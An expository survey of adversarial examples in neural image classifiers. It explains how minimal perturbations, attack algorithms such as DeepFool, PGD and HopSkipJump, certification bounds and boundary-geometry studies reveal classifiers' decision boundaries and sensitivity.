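# Adversarial examples as probes of decision boundaries and sensitivity in neural networks

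## What a perturbation that flips a network's answer measures

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a neural network give a different answer, even though a person would still give the input its original label. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. Security engineers study adversarial examples because attackers can use them to get past spam filters or malware detectors. Other researchers look for the smallest change that flips an answer to measure how close the input was to a different answer, and in which direction, though they disagree about what else that change shows.

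Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined an ordinary image classifier that labels 94.78% of unaltered test photographs correctly. If an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, the classifier's accuracy falls to zero. That zero is its robust accuracy, the fraction of test images that it labels correctly under every perturbation of the allowed size. A decade of work has raised robust accuracy, but no network has come close to human vision.

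### Boundary, margin and gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, which for a grey image means one number per pixel, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit, so crossing it changes the answer. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) describes the classifier as dividing input space into regions that each have a single label. The minimal perturbation of an input is the shortest change that flips the answer, and its length is the input's margin. Some authors also use "margin" for the gap between the two highest logits. *MMA Training* (2018) uses the word on its own only for the distance in input space, as the following sections do.

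Which perturbation is shortest depends on the norm, a measure of the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Changing one corner pixel by 0.1 has the same ℓ∞ size as changing all 10,000 pixels of an image by 0.1, but the second change is 100 times larger in the ℓ2 norm. Neither norm is a very good measure of how noticeable a change is to people.

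The smallest perturbation that flips a classifier's answer is not always adversarial. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) trained a linear classifier on images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either all black or all white. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. The minimal perturbation therefore turns a black right half grey, and a larger perturbation in the same direction turns it white, at which point a person would change the label too. None of these images has an adversarial example, although each has a margin. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), adversarial examples exist for a linear classifier where an input lies farther from the true boundary between the classes than from the classifier's boundary.

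Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input moves a given amount in a given direction. The input gradient summarises sensitivity at a point by giving the direction in which a chosen output rises fastest and how fast it rises. For a very small step, the change in output is the dot product of the step and the gradient.

### The linear case

Suppose there are two classes and a single score, w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. A positive score means the first class and a negative score the second, so the boundary is the flat surface on which the score is zero. Adding a perturbation r changes the score by w·r. Among all perturbations of a given ℓ2 length, the one that points along w (or directly against it) changes the score most, by ‖w‖₂ times that length. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a length of at least

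|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂,

and the minimal perturbation is −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖₂², the perpendicular from x to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, build their method for real networks on this formula. Under the ℓ∞ norm the best perturbation moves every pixel by the same amount, each in the direction that its weight's sign dictates, and the margin becomes |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

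Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score per pixel, or 1 in total. An image with a score of −0.9 therefore changes class, even though no pixel has changed by more than 0.01. That is less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary grey scale, too small a change for anybody to see. By contrast, turning one pixel from black to white changes the score by only 0.01.

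The size of this change depends almost entirely on the perturbation's direction. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth of the change the chosen pattern produces. A random pattern would have to move pixels across their whole range to match it. A classifier can therefore be stable under heavy noise and still have a tiny margin.

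The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations point in the same direction in this example because the weights are equal. If two pixels instead have weights 3 and 1 and the score is −4, the ℓ2-minimal perturbation is (1.2, 0.4) and the ℓ∞-minimal one is (1, 1). The pattern of a perturbation therefore depends partly on the choice of norm, and any interpretation of the pattern has to account for that.

When there are more than two classes, the distance to the boundary with each other class is the gap between the predicted class's logit and that class's logit, divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The class with the nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest logit. If a class's logit trails by 1 and the difference vector has length 0.5, the boundary is 2 units away, but if the logit trails by 3 and the difference vector has length 3, the boundary is only 1 unit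 away.

### Slope, distance and direction

It is easy to confuse the slope at a point (the length of the input gradient there), the distance from the point to the boundary (the margin), and the direction of the minimal perturbation. In a linear model, the weight vector w determines both the slope and the direction, and dividing the score by the slope gives the distance. But the slope alone does not determine the distance, because doubling every weight and the constant b doubles the slope and leaves every margin unchanged.

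In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network divides input space into flat-sided cells and computes a linear function in each, with weights specific to that cell. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the linear formula, applied with the local weights, gives the true margin if that distance is no greater than the distance to the nearest wall of the cell. Beyond that wall the weights change, so the decision boundary may be nearer or farther than the distance calculated from the local weights.

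An attacker may be able to reach a decision boundary even when the classifier's score is nearly flat around the input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, trained classifiers to tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords, then altered malicious files by following the gradient of the score. This mostly stalled against small neural networks because the score was so flat around the malicious files that the gradient gave no usable direction, which made the networks look robust. The attack succeeded far more often when the team added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones.

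The opposite mistake is to infer from a steep slope that a flip is nearby. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, could magnify a change. The limits for its eight weighted layers multiply to nearly 800,000. As the team pointed out, a large limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would have ruled them out.

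The shortest perturbation that flips an answer can also point in a different direction from the gradient at the original image, so a flip found in one step can be a poor guide to it. On GoogLeNet, another image classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a single step along the sign of the gradient with their own procedure, which recomputes the gradient as it goes. The single-step perturbations averaged 4.7% of the image's ℓ2 length, and the procedure's averaged 0.19%. Part of that 25-fold gap comes from how the methods were compared, since the sign step suits the ℓ∞ norm and the team used one step size for all images, large enough to flip 90% of them.

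*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that nobody can in general compute the exact margin of a real network. The size of any perturbation that flips the answer is an upper limit on the margin. A failed search doesn't set a lower limit, because it may have missed a perturbation that works. Published robust accuracies are also upper limits, since a stronger attack can only lower them. According to the same study, the boundary is close in a few directions and much farther away in most, as in the example with 10,000 pixels.

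### The discovery and the linear explanation

The PDF experiments come from the first of two 2013 papers that made the effect known. Biggio and colleagues almost always evaded a linear classifier by adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious file. The success rate was only slightly lower for a simulated attacker who had no access to the detector's weights and instead attacked a substitute trained on 100 files. This is an early case of transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one model also flips the answer of another. The team also altered an image of a handwritten "3" so that a linear classifier labeled it a "7", though it looked only faintly like a 7.

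Szegedy and colleagues found the effect in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its legal range, and succeeded for every network and sample they tried. For handwritten digits, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left 51% correctly classified.

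Szegedy and colleagues' transfer results surprised people most, though the numbers are more modest than later accounts suggest. Perturbations computed on one digit network raised the error of a second network, trained on entirely different images, to only 5.9%, against 2.4% for noise of similar size. When enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, they produced 43% errors, against 2.7% for noise. The directions therefore transferred, but the perturbations had to be larger to cause many errors in the second network. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through input space, as the rational numbers lie among the reals.

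A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the pocket explanation and attributed adversarial examples to linearity instead. If a linear model has n weights of average magnitude m, moving each input coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is, so in high dimensions many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the score. They argued that networks with ReLU units are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. This idea led to the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, moving each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the network's training error. With ε = 0.25, it made a digit network misclassify 89.4% of test images. They also found adversarial examples in long, unbroken stretches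 along the gradient's direction, which is hard to reconcile with scattered pockets.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also uses linearity to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. It proposes that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. When a deep network and a shallow linear one both misclassified a perturbed digit, the linear one gave the deep network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a model built from localised, strongly non-linear units, the figure was 54.3% of the cases where it and the deep network both erred.

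The same paper made adversarial training practical. This method trains a network on perturbed inputs with their original labels, to keep small perturbations from flipping its answer. In the paper's digit experiment, it cut the error on perturbed images from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained this way is called a robust model, and one trained in the ordinary way is called a standard model. Robustness is a matter of degree, and when the retrained network did fail, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%.

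The linear explanation is incomplete. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score w·x also grows with the number of pixels. With four times as many pixels in the worked example, the same change of 0.01 would move the score by 4, but the images' own scores would also grow about fourfold. They checked this by enlarging digit images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, and the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier were just as visible as before. Their black-and-white example also shows that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's premise directly. If the premise held literally, an image and its adversarial example would lie in the same linear cell. They lay in different cells, and the network's slope changed more often along the adversarial direction than along random ones.

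The linear picture is still partly useful. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023) confined attacks to a subspace of the input and found that their success followed a formula from a toy linear model. Under the ℓ2 norm, an attacker restricted to a quarter of the dimensions needs about twice as large a perturbation as an unrestricted one. A network can be nonlinear in many small places and still respond to a perturbation roughly as a linear function would. Linearity doesn't explain why the trained weights point in directions that people find meaningless, or why separate networks share those directions.

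### Five answers to what the perturbation reveals

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still found no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples. Researchers hold five main views. The first is that perturbations trace the shape of the decision boundary, which lies close to the data in some directions and curves in particular ways. The second is that high dimension and an ordinary error rate together produce a nearby boundary, whatever the network has learned. The third is that perturbations act on brittle features, which are patterns in the data that do help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. The fourth attributes at least some perturbations to defects of one trained model that other models do not share. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) develop the fifth in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference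 Between Features in Superposition*. On this view, the network stores more properties of the input than a layer has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap and changing one disturbs the others.

These views can all be partly true, but they imply different interpretations of the same measurement. Suppose a faint pattern changes a network's answer for a photograph from "dog" to "cat". If the pattern is a brittle feature, it is evidence about photographs of dogs and cats, and a second network trained on them should respond to it too. If it exploits a defect, it is evidence about one training run, which is useful for debugging that model but misleading about any other. If it works through overlapping directions, its shape reflects how the network packs its internal representation, and an analyst might find no cat-like pattern in the photographs. If high dimension and ordinary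 error are enough to put a boundary that close to the photograph, the short distance alone is not evidence about dogs or cats.

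## How the nearest point on the boundary is found

No formula gives the margin of a deep network, so researchers use search algorithms to look for the nearest boundary point. Most of these algorithms were first developed as attacks and are still called attacks. A weak search overestimates the distance to the boundary and may also return the wrong direction.

### DeepFool

DeepFool, the method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on the linear formula, treats the network as linear around the current image, solves that easier problem exactly, and then checks the result against the real network. It repeats four steps:

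1. Compute every class's logit and the input gradient of each logit.
2. For each rival class, divide the logit gap (how far the rival trails the original class) by the length of the gradient gap (the rival's gradient minus the original class's gradient). If the network were linear, the result would be the distance to the boundary with that rival.
3. Move the image to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
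4. Stop if the network's answer has changed. Otherwise, start again from the new point.

Suppose an input has only two coordinates, and a network gives it a logit of 6 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 3 for "fox". The gradient gap for "cat" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so the cat boundary appears to be 2 / 1 = 2 units away. The gradient gap for "fox" is (−1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, so the fox boundary appears to be 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 units away. DeepFool therefore steps toward "fox", even though "cat" has the higher logit. The step is the logit gap divided by the squared length of the gradient gap, times the gradient gap, which gives 3 / 6.25 × (−1.5, 2) = (−0.72, 0.96).

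If the network were linear, "dog" and "fox" would now tie. Suppose instead that it is nonlinear, and that at the new point "fox" still trails by 0.5, its gradient gap is now (0, 2), and "cat" is still farther away. The next step is then (0, 0.25), and the two steps add up to (−0.72, 1.21), a perturbation of length 1.41. The search often ends exactly on the boundary, where the classes tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

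With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. On one network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it took about 1.1 seconds per image. The search that Szegedy and colleagues had used took more than 50 seconds and found slightly longer perturbations.

DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, as its inventors acknowledged, because it picks each step without looking ahead and stops as soon as the label changes. In the example, the cat boundary might curve to within 1.3 units of the original point in a direction that DeepFool does not search.

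Some studies stop after the second step of the first round and use the smallest quotient as the margin. This estimate can be too small, and no perturbation of that length is known to change the class. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, compared it with the distance to the closest boundary point they could find, using a network that tells ships from planes. The estimate was about half that distance for images very near the boundary, and for some others it was too small by a factor of 20 or more. Following the same direction until the classes tied was much more accurate, with distances averaging 1.06 times the closest one found. For 7% of images, however, that path left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

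### Shortest perturbation or fixed budget

Other methods use more computation to find a shorter perturbation. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) describes several. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 method minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the original class's remaining lead over the highest-scoring other class. Once the network's answer changes, the lead counts as zero, so only shortening the perturbation reduces the sum. The result depends on the weight, so the method repeats the search with different weights.

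DDN (decoupling direction and norm) does not need a weight to balance the size of the perturbation against misclassification. It keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original image and turns it towards directions that raise the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It shrinks the sphere if the perturbation changes the network's classification and enlarges it otherwise. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends the idea to other norms. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) linearises the boundary as DeepFool does, but pulls each step back towards the original image and keeps searching after the classification first changes.

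Brau and colleagues measured how much the extra computation helps. The table gives average ℓ2 distances for images fairly near the boundary, for one network trained on handwritten digits and another trained on CIFAR-10. The two networks scale their inputs differently, so distances are comparable only within a column.

| Search | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Network evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
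| DeepFool | 1.526 | 0.346 | 2 to 3 per class |
| DDN | 1.287 | 0.338 | 1,000 |
| Repeated penalty search, similar to Carlini and Wagner's | 1.198 | 0.289 | about 30,000 to 51,000 |
| Shortest of the three for each image | 1.172 | 0.283 | |

DeepFool's perturbations were 30% longer than the shortest known ones for digits and 22% longer for CIFAR-10. No single method found the shortest perturbation for every image, so the last row is lower than every other row.

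Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common attack in robustness research, tests whether a perturbation within a size budget ε changes the predicted class, but doesn't look for the smallest one that does. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, defines the problem as finding the perturbation within ε that maximises the training loss. PGD starts at a random point within the budget, takes a step that raises the loss, moves back to the edge of the allowed region if the step went outside it, and repeats. Since the loss usually keeps rising beyond the decision boundary, PGD tends to end with a perturbation of about size ε.

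In an example from Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, a search of this kind with a budget of 0.5 changed an image's classification from ship to plane at a distance of 0.494, although the closest boundary point they found was only 0.178 away. The directions from the image to these two points differed by 12.7 degrees. For another image, whose closest known boundary point was 2.14 away, the same budget would not have changed the classification or given an estimate of the distance.

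A fixed-budget search can still measure distance if researchers run it with many budgets and keep the smallest one that works. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this when it compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. An attack scores 100 if, for each image, it matches the shortest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, DDN and a version of PGD with an adaptive step size both scored 93, and two implementations of DeepFool scored 41 and 32. Even a score of 100 would not prove that the perturbations are minimal, because shorter ones may exist that none of the attacks found.

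An attack's score also depends on its implementation. Under another norm, adaptive PGD scored 91 in its inventors' code and 26 in a widely used library. The library's version restarted the search five times instead of once, so it used up its allowance of network evaluations before trying smaller perturbation budgets.

### Searching with labels alone

A boundary point is easy to find even when a system returns only a label, without logits or gradients. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between the original image and any image with a different label. Bisection locates a change by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping a half whose ends have different labels. Each test halves the segment, so twenty tests locate a boundary point to within a millionth of the starting distance, but that point may be far from the boundary point nearest the original image.

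The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from a point on the boundary and moves along it to get closer to the original image. At each iteration it takes a random sideways step, then a small step towards the original image, and keeps the result only if the network still gives the wrong label. HopSkipJump, a later method from 2019, uses queries more efficiently. It adds many small random changes to a boundary point and records which of them produce the wrong label. Comparing the changes that do with those that don't gives an approximation of the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which a method with access to the network would compute from the gradients. HopSkipJump steps in that direction, then uses a binary search between the new point and the original image to return to the boundary.

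Ten runs of the Boundary Attack on one image settled on essentially two different perturbations of similar length. The measured distance was therefore fairly stable, but which perturbation a run found depended on chance, so anyone interpreting the result of a single run would have seen only one of the two. Other methods search for many mutually perpendicular directions that reach the boundary, to map its shape. All of these searches assume that an input can change gradually, which is true of pixels but not of words.

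### How far the searches overshoot

The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point on the boundary. Any perturbation that changes the model's prediction is at least that large, so a search can only overestimate the margin. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) uses DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner distances as upper limits on the margin. According to *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020), a successful Carlini–Wagner search can be guaranteed to end at a boundary point with no closer boundary point nearby, but not at the closest point on the whole boundary.

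Measuring the overshoot requires the exact margin. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how to find it by using a solver to check whether any input within a given radius is classified differently, then shrinking the radius until the solver proves that none is. Marro and Lombardi proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

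Marro and Lombardi computed exact ℓ∞ margins for about 2,250 images from each of two datasets, on networks with only 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The project took about 45,000 core-hours. For each image, they compared the exact margin with the shortest perturbation found by any of six attacks or by random noise. On average, this perturbation was 4.1% longer than the true margin for handwritten digits and 2.2% longer for CIFAR-10. The overshoot was regular enough for a straight-line fit to correct most of it.

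These numbers are reassuring for anyone who uses attacks to measure distance to the boundary, with two reservations. The solver failed to settle 12% of the digit cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases, and the team excluded them, though they may be the cases where attacks do worst. Nobody has shown that the error stays at the same few per cent for networks a thousand times larger.

### Lower bounds

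A lower bound on the distance to the boundary requires a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the network's answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such a proof a certificate. The crudest certificate divides the logit gap by a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Szegedy and colleagues' figures imply a limit of nearly 800,000 for AlexNet, so a logit gap of 8 would certify a distance of only about 0.00001.

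Verification tools follow a whole region of inputs through the network. The simplest version tracks only the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. This is quick, but the resulting ranges can be too wide. For example, if two units both copy the same pixel, whose value lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the interval calculation allows anything from −1 to 1. Better tools use sloping bounds instead of flat ones, and split the problem into cases according to whether a ReLU unit is on or off. If the original class still leads in the worst case of every branch, the nearest boundary point lies outside the radius tested. Splitting every uncertain unit would give an exact answer, but the number of cases can double with each unit.

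*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems on which verification tools compete. They include image networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers and two vision transformers (a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). The transformers have two and three layers and label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For these, each tool has 100 seconds per image to determine whether any ℓ∞ change of up to 1/255 changes the network's label. Rounding errors can make different software give different answers for a point very close to the boundary, so the organisers put a counterexample in a separate category if the network's computed output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001.

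Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, scales to much larger networks. It builds a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

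R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the new classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ.

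Brau and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. A large smoothed radius therefore does not give a lower bound on the original network's margin, and it is little help in locating that network's boundary.

Brau and colleagues' own method applies to the original network. It moves from the original image in a straight line along the gradient computed there until the network's answer changes, at distance t. The margin cannot exceed t. They prove that, for images close enough to the boundary, the margin is also greater than t/ρ, where ρ is a constant between √2 and 2. This holds because near a smooth boundary the gradient at the image points almost along the shortest path to the boundary, and the nearby stretch of boundary is almost flat. With ρ = 1.46 and t = 0.10, the margin lies between 0.068 and 0.10.

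The inequality holds only for images close enough to the boundary, in a zone whose width depends on how sharply the gradient turns nearby. Nobody can compute this width for a real network, so the team estimated it from test images. For their CIFAR-10 network and ρ = 1.46, the estimate was 0.13. They then attacked images inside the estimated zones with perturbations shorter than t/ρ. No attack succeeded on the digit or traffic-sign networks, but a few did on the CIFAR-10 and clothing networks. The inequality is proved, but applying it to a particular image relies on an estimate that is sometimes wrong.

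### The gap between the bounds in current work

Recent studies mostly report the gap between the upper and lower bounds as a share of images at a fixed perturbation budget. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

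In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained networks to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, one such network kept 68.4% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, and the verifier certified 65.1%, so for about 3% of the images it is unknown whether the margin exceeds 2/255. At 8/255, a second network kept 36.7% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified 35.8%.

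The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is much wider for networks that had only ordinary adversarial training. The network from which the first one learned kept 72.4% accuracy under the same attacks at 2/255, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero. Ten images are a small sample, but on this evidence the network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between 0% and 72.4%. The easily verified network's narrow gap came with a loss of accuracy on unaltered images, from 88.7% to 79.2%.

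For a single network, the gap can also grow with the budget. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that it grew in networks that label every pixel of an image, partly because the certificates are tight only for small perturbations. *E-Globe* (2026) compared both kinds of bound with the exact worst output a network can produce within a given budget. On ten images of digits, the error of fast verification methods grew substantially when the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.1. PGD's results on CIFAR-10 were also loose, and it gave no bound when it found no flip.

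The exact margins of Marro and Lombardi's tiny networks remain the best guide to the gap in distance, which none of these figures measures. Most research on what perturbations reveal uses standard or adversarially trained networks of ordinary size. The distances found for these networks are upper bounds, and there are no useful lower bounds.

### When gradients mislead

A gradient-based search can fail badly when the gradient carries no usable information, as in Biggio and colleagues' experiment with PDF files. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of eight grey levels before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search stalls, even though the boundary may be as close as before.

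Simple rescaling can have the same effect. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 doesn't move its decision boundaries. But the usual training loss depends on the probability that the network gives the correct class, and the rescaling pushes that probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss's gradient to zero. PGD on that loss then has no direction to step in. DeepFool is unaffected because the logit gap and the gradient gap both grow by a factor of 1,000, so their quotient stays the same.

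Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this problem famous in 2018 with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless, random or numerically unstable. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. For defences with a step like rounding, they ran the step as usual but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

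Their work also made a set of checks standard. An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step. An attack with access to gradients should beat one that uses only labels or transfers perturbations from another network. Random noise should not produce label flips that the search missed. If any of these checks fails, the search has not found the nearest boundary points, and its distances are too long.

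Another check is to run the attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack can then turn any image into any other, so it should change the network's answer on every image. Cinà and colleagues ran this check on all their implementations. One version of DeepFool changed the answer on only 85% of CIFAR-10 images under the ℓ2 norm, and another attack did so on 38%. These failures suggest a fault in the search rather than a robust network.

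Passing these checks doesn't prove that a search is good, so researchers also try new random starts and different losses. The choice of loss can matter a great deal. In Cinà and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests on ImageNet photographs, one implementation of adaptive PGD scored 39 out of 100 with the ordinary training loss. Another scored 97 with a loss that is based on differences between logits and doesn't change when the logits are rescaled.

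## View one: perturbations map the shape of the boundary

A minimal ℓ2 perturbation moves an input to the nearest point on the decision boundary. It gives both the position of that point and the boundary's orientation there, because the shortest line from a point to a smooth surface meets the surface at a right angle. If the line met the surface at a slant, sliding its end along the surface would shorten it. Many perturbations together give the boundary's shape. This view doesn't depend on why adversarial examples exist, so people who disagree about whether perturbations exploit real patterns, defects or overlapping representations can all accept these measurements, provided the search came close to the nearest boundary point.

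### How far away the boundary is in other directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out what the margin implies for the distance in other directions. They pick a random subspace with m of the input's d dimensions and ask for the shortest perturbation inside it that flips the answer. If the boundary is flat or nearly flat, the length of that perturbation is about

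√(d/m) × the margin.

If the boundary is flat, an attacker confined to the subspace can use only the part of the perpendicular direction that lies inside the subspace. A random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space captures on average m/d of a vector's squared length, and so about √(m/d) of its length. The usable slope is therefore multiplied by about √(m/d), and the distance to the boundary by about √(d/m).

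A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions. Along a random direction, the boundary is typically about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) farther away than at its nearest point, so a network's errors under random noise carry information about its margins. By the same square-root scaling, an attacker who can choose any direction within a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimal length, which may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues built perturbations only from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and places. These perturbations spanned a subspace with about 1/228 of the image's dimensions, and a combination too faint to see changed a network's answer to "pineapple".

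They tested the formula on four image networks with 1,000 images each. Down to a hundredth of the dimensions, the average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. Individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the digit network at the smallest subspace and 0.08 or less for the two ImageNet networks. (ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.)

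The proof for nonlinear networks requires the boundary to be very flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point without crossing it. For a subspace with m of the d input dimensions, this radius must be at least about 5 × d/m times the margin. That is 500 times the margin for a hundredth of the dimensions, and more than 750,000 times the margin for a single direction in the 224 by 224 image. The researchers could not compute this radius for a real network, but two-dimensional slices of the boundary looked flat enough for subspaces with about a thousandth of the dimensions. The factor of 388 therefore extrapolates beyond what they proved or tested systematically, though the formula may well hold where the proof's condition fails.

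### One connected region per class

A single distance to the boundary does not show whether a class's region is connected. Szegedy and colleagues' guess about scattered pockets suggests that the region is in many pieces, with adversarial examples in the small ones. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018) by looking for paths within the region between two images with the same predicted label. They first checked the straight line between the images. If it left the region, they moved its midpoint into the region by the shortest route and repeated the procedure on both halves.

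They did this for 1,000 pairs of photographs, 1,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial example with the same predicted label, and 1,000 pairs of a photograph and perturbed random noise. They found a path for every pair. The paths had ten intermediate points on average and were only about 0.01% longer than the straight line. On this evidence, an adversarial example that a network labels "puma" lies in the same connected region as the photographs of pumas.

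These regions are connected but not convex. A weighted average of two images from the same region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but averages of five or more usually fell outside. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found much the same in their small network, where 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified ships in the test set stayed within the "ship" region. Chains of lines that stayed inside the region connected every pair of ships.

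Both teams checked only certain points along each line, so they could have missed a very thin sliver of another class. Connectedness may also reflect the network's design more than what it learned. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that some networks can produce only connected regions if no hidden layer is wider than the input. For networks with several hidden layers, the proof requires units whose output can take any real value, so it does not cover ReLU units, which most of the networks in these experiments use.

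*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) extended the search from paths to surfaces. Its method takes a closed loop of points with one label and searches for a two-dimensional patch that fills the loop and has the same label throughout. If it finds one, the loop doesn't go around a hole in the region.

### Where the boundary curves

To describe a surface near a point, geometers slice it with a plane that contains the perpendicular and one direction along the surface. The slice is a curve, and its curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best at that point. For a decision boundary, the curvature in direction v is

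vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖),

where F is the gap between the two tied classes' logits, ∇F is its gradient and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The principal curvatures are the values along a particular set of mutually perpendicular directions, which includes the directions of greatest and least curvature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures. By the usual convention, curvature is positive where the boundary bends round the image, like the inside of a bowl, and negative where it bends away, like the outside of a ball.

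Fawzi and colleagues computed principal curvatures at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two small networks. Most were close to zero, but the boundary curved strongly in a few directions, some positively and some negatively, with a bias towards negative values. They used this bias to detect adversarial examples. The boundary curves the opposite way when seen from an adversarial example just across it, so its average curvature tends to be positive.

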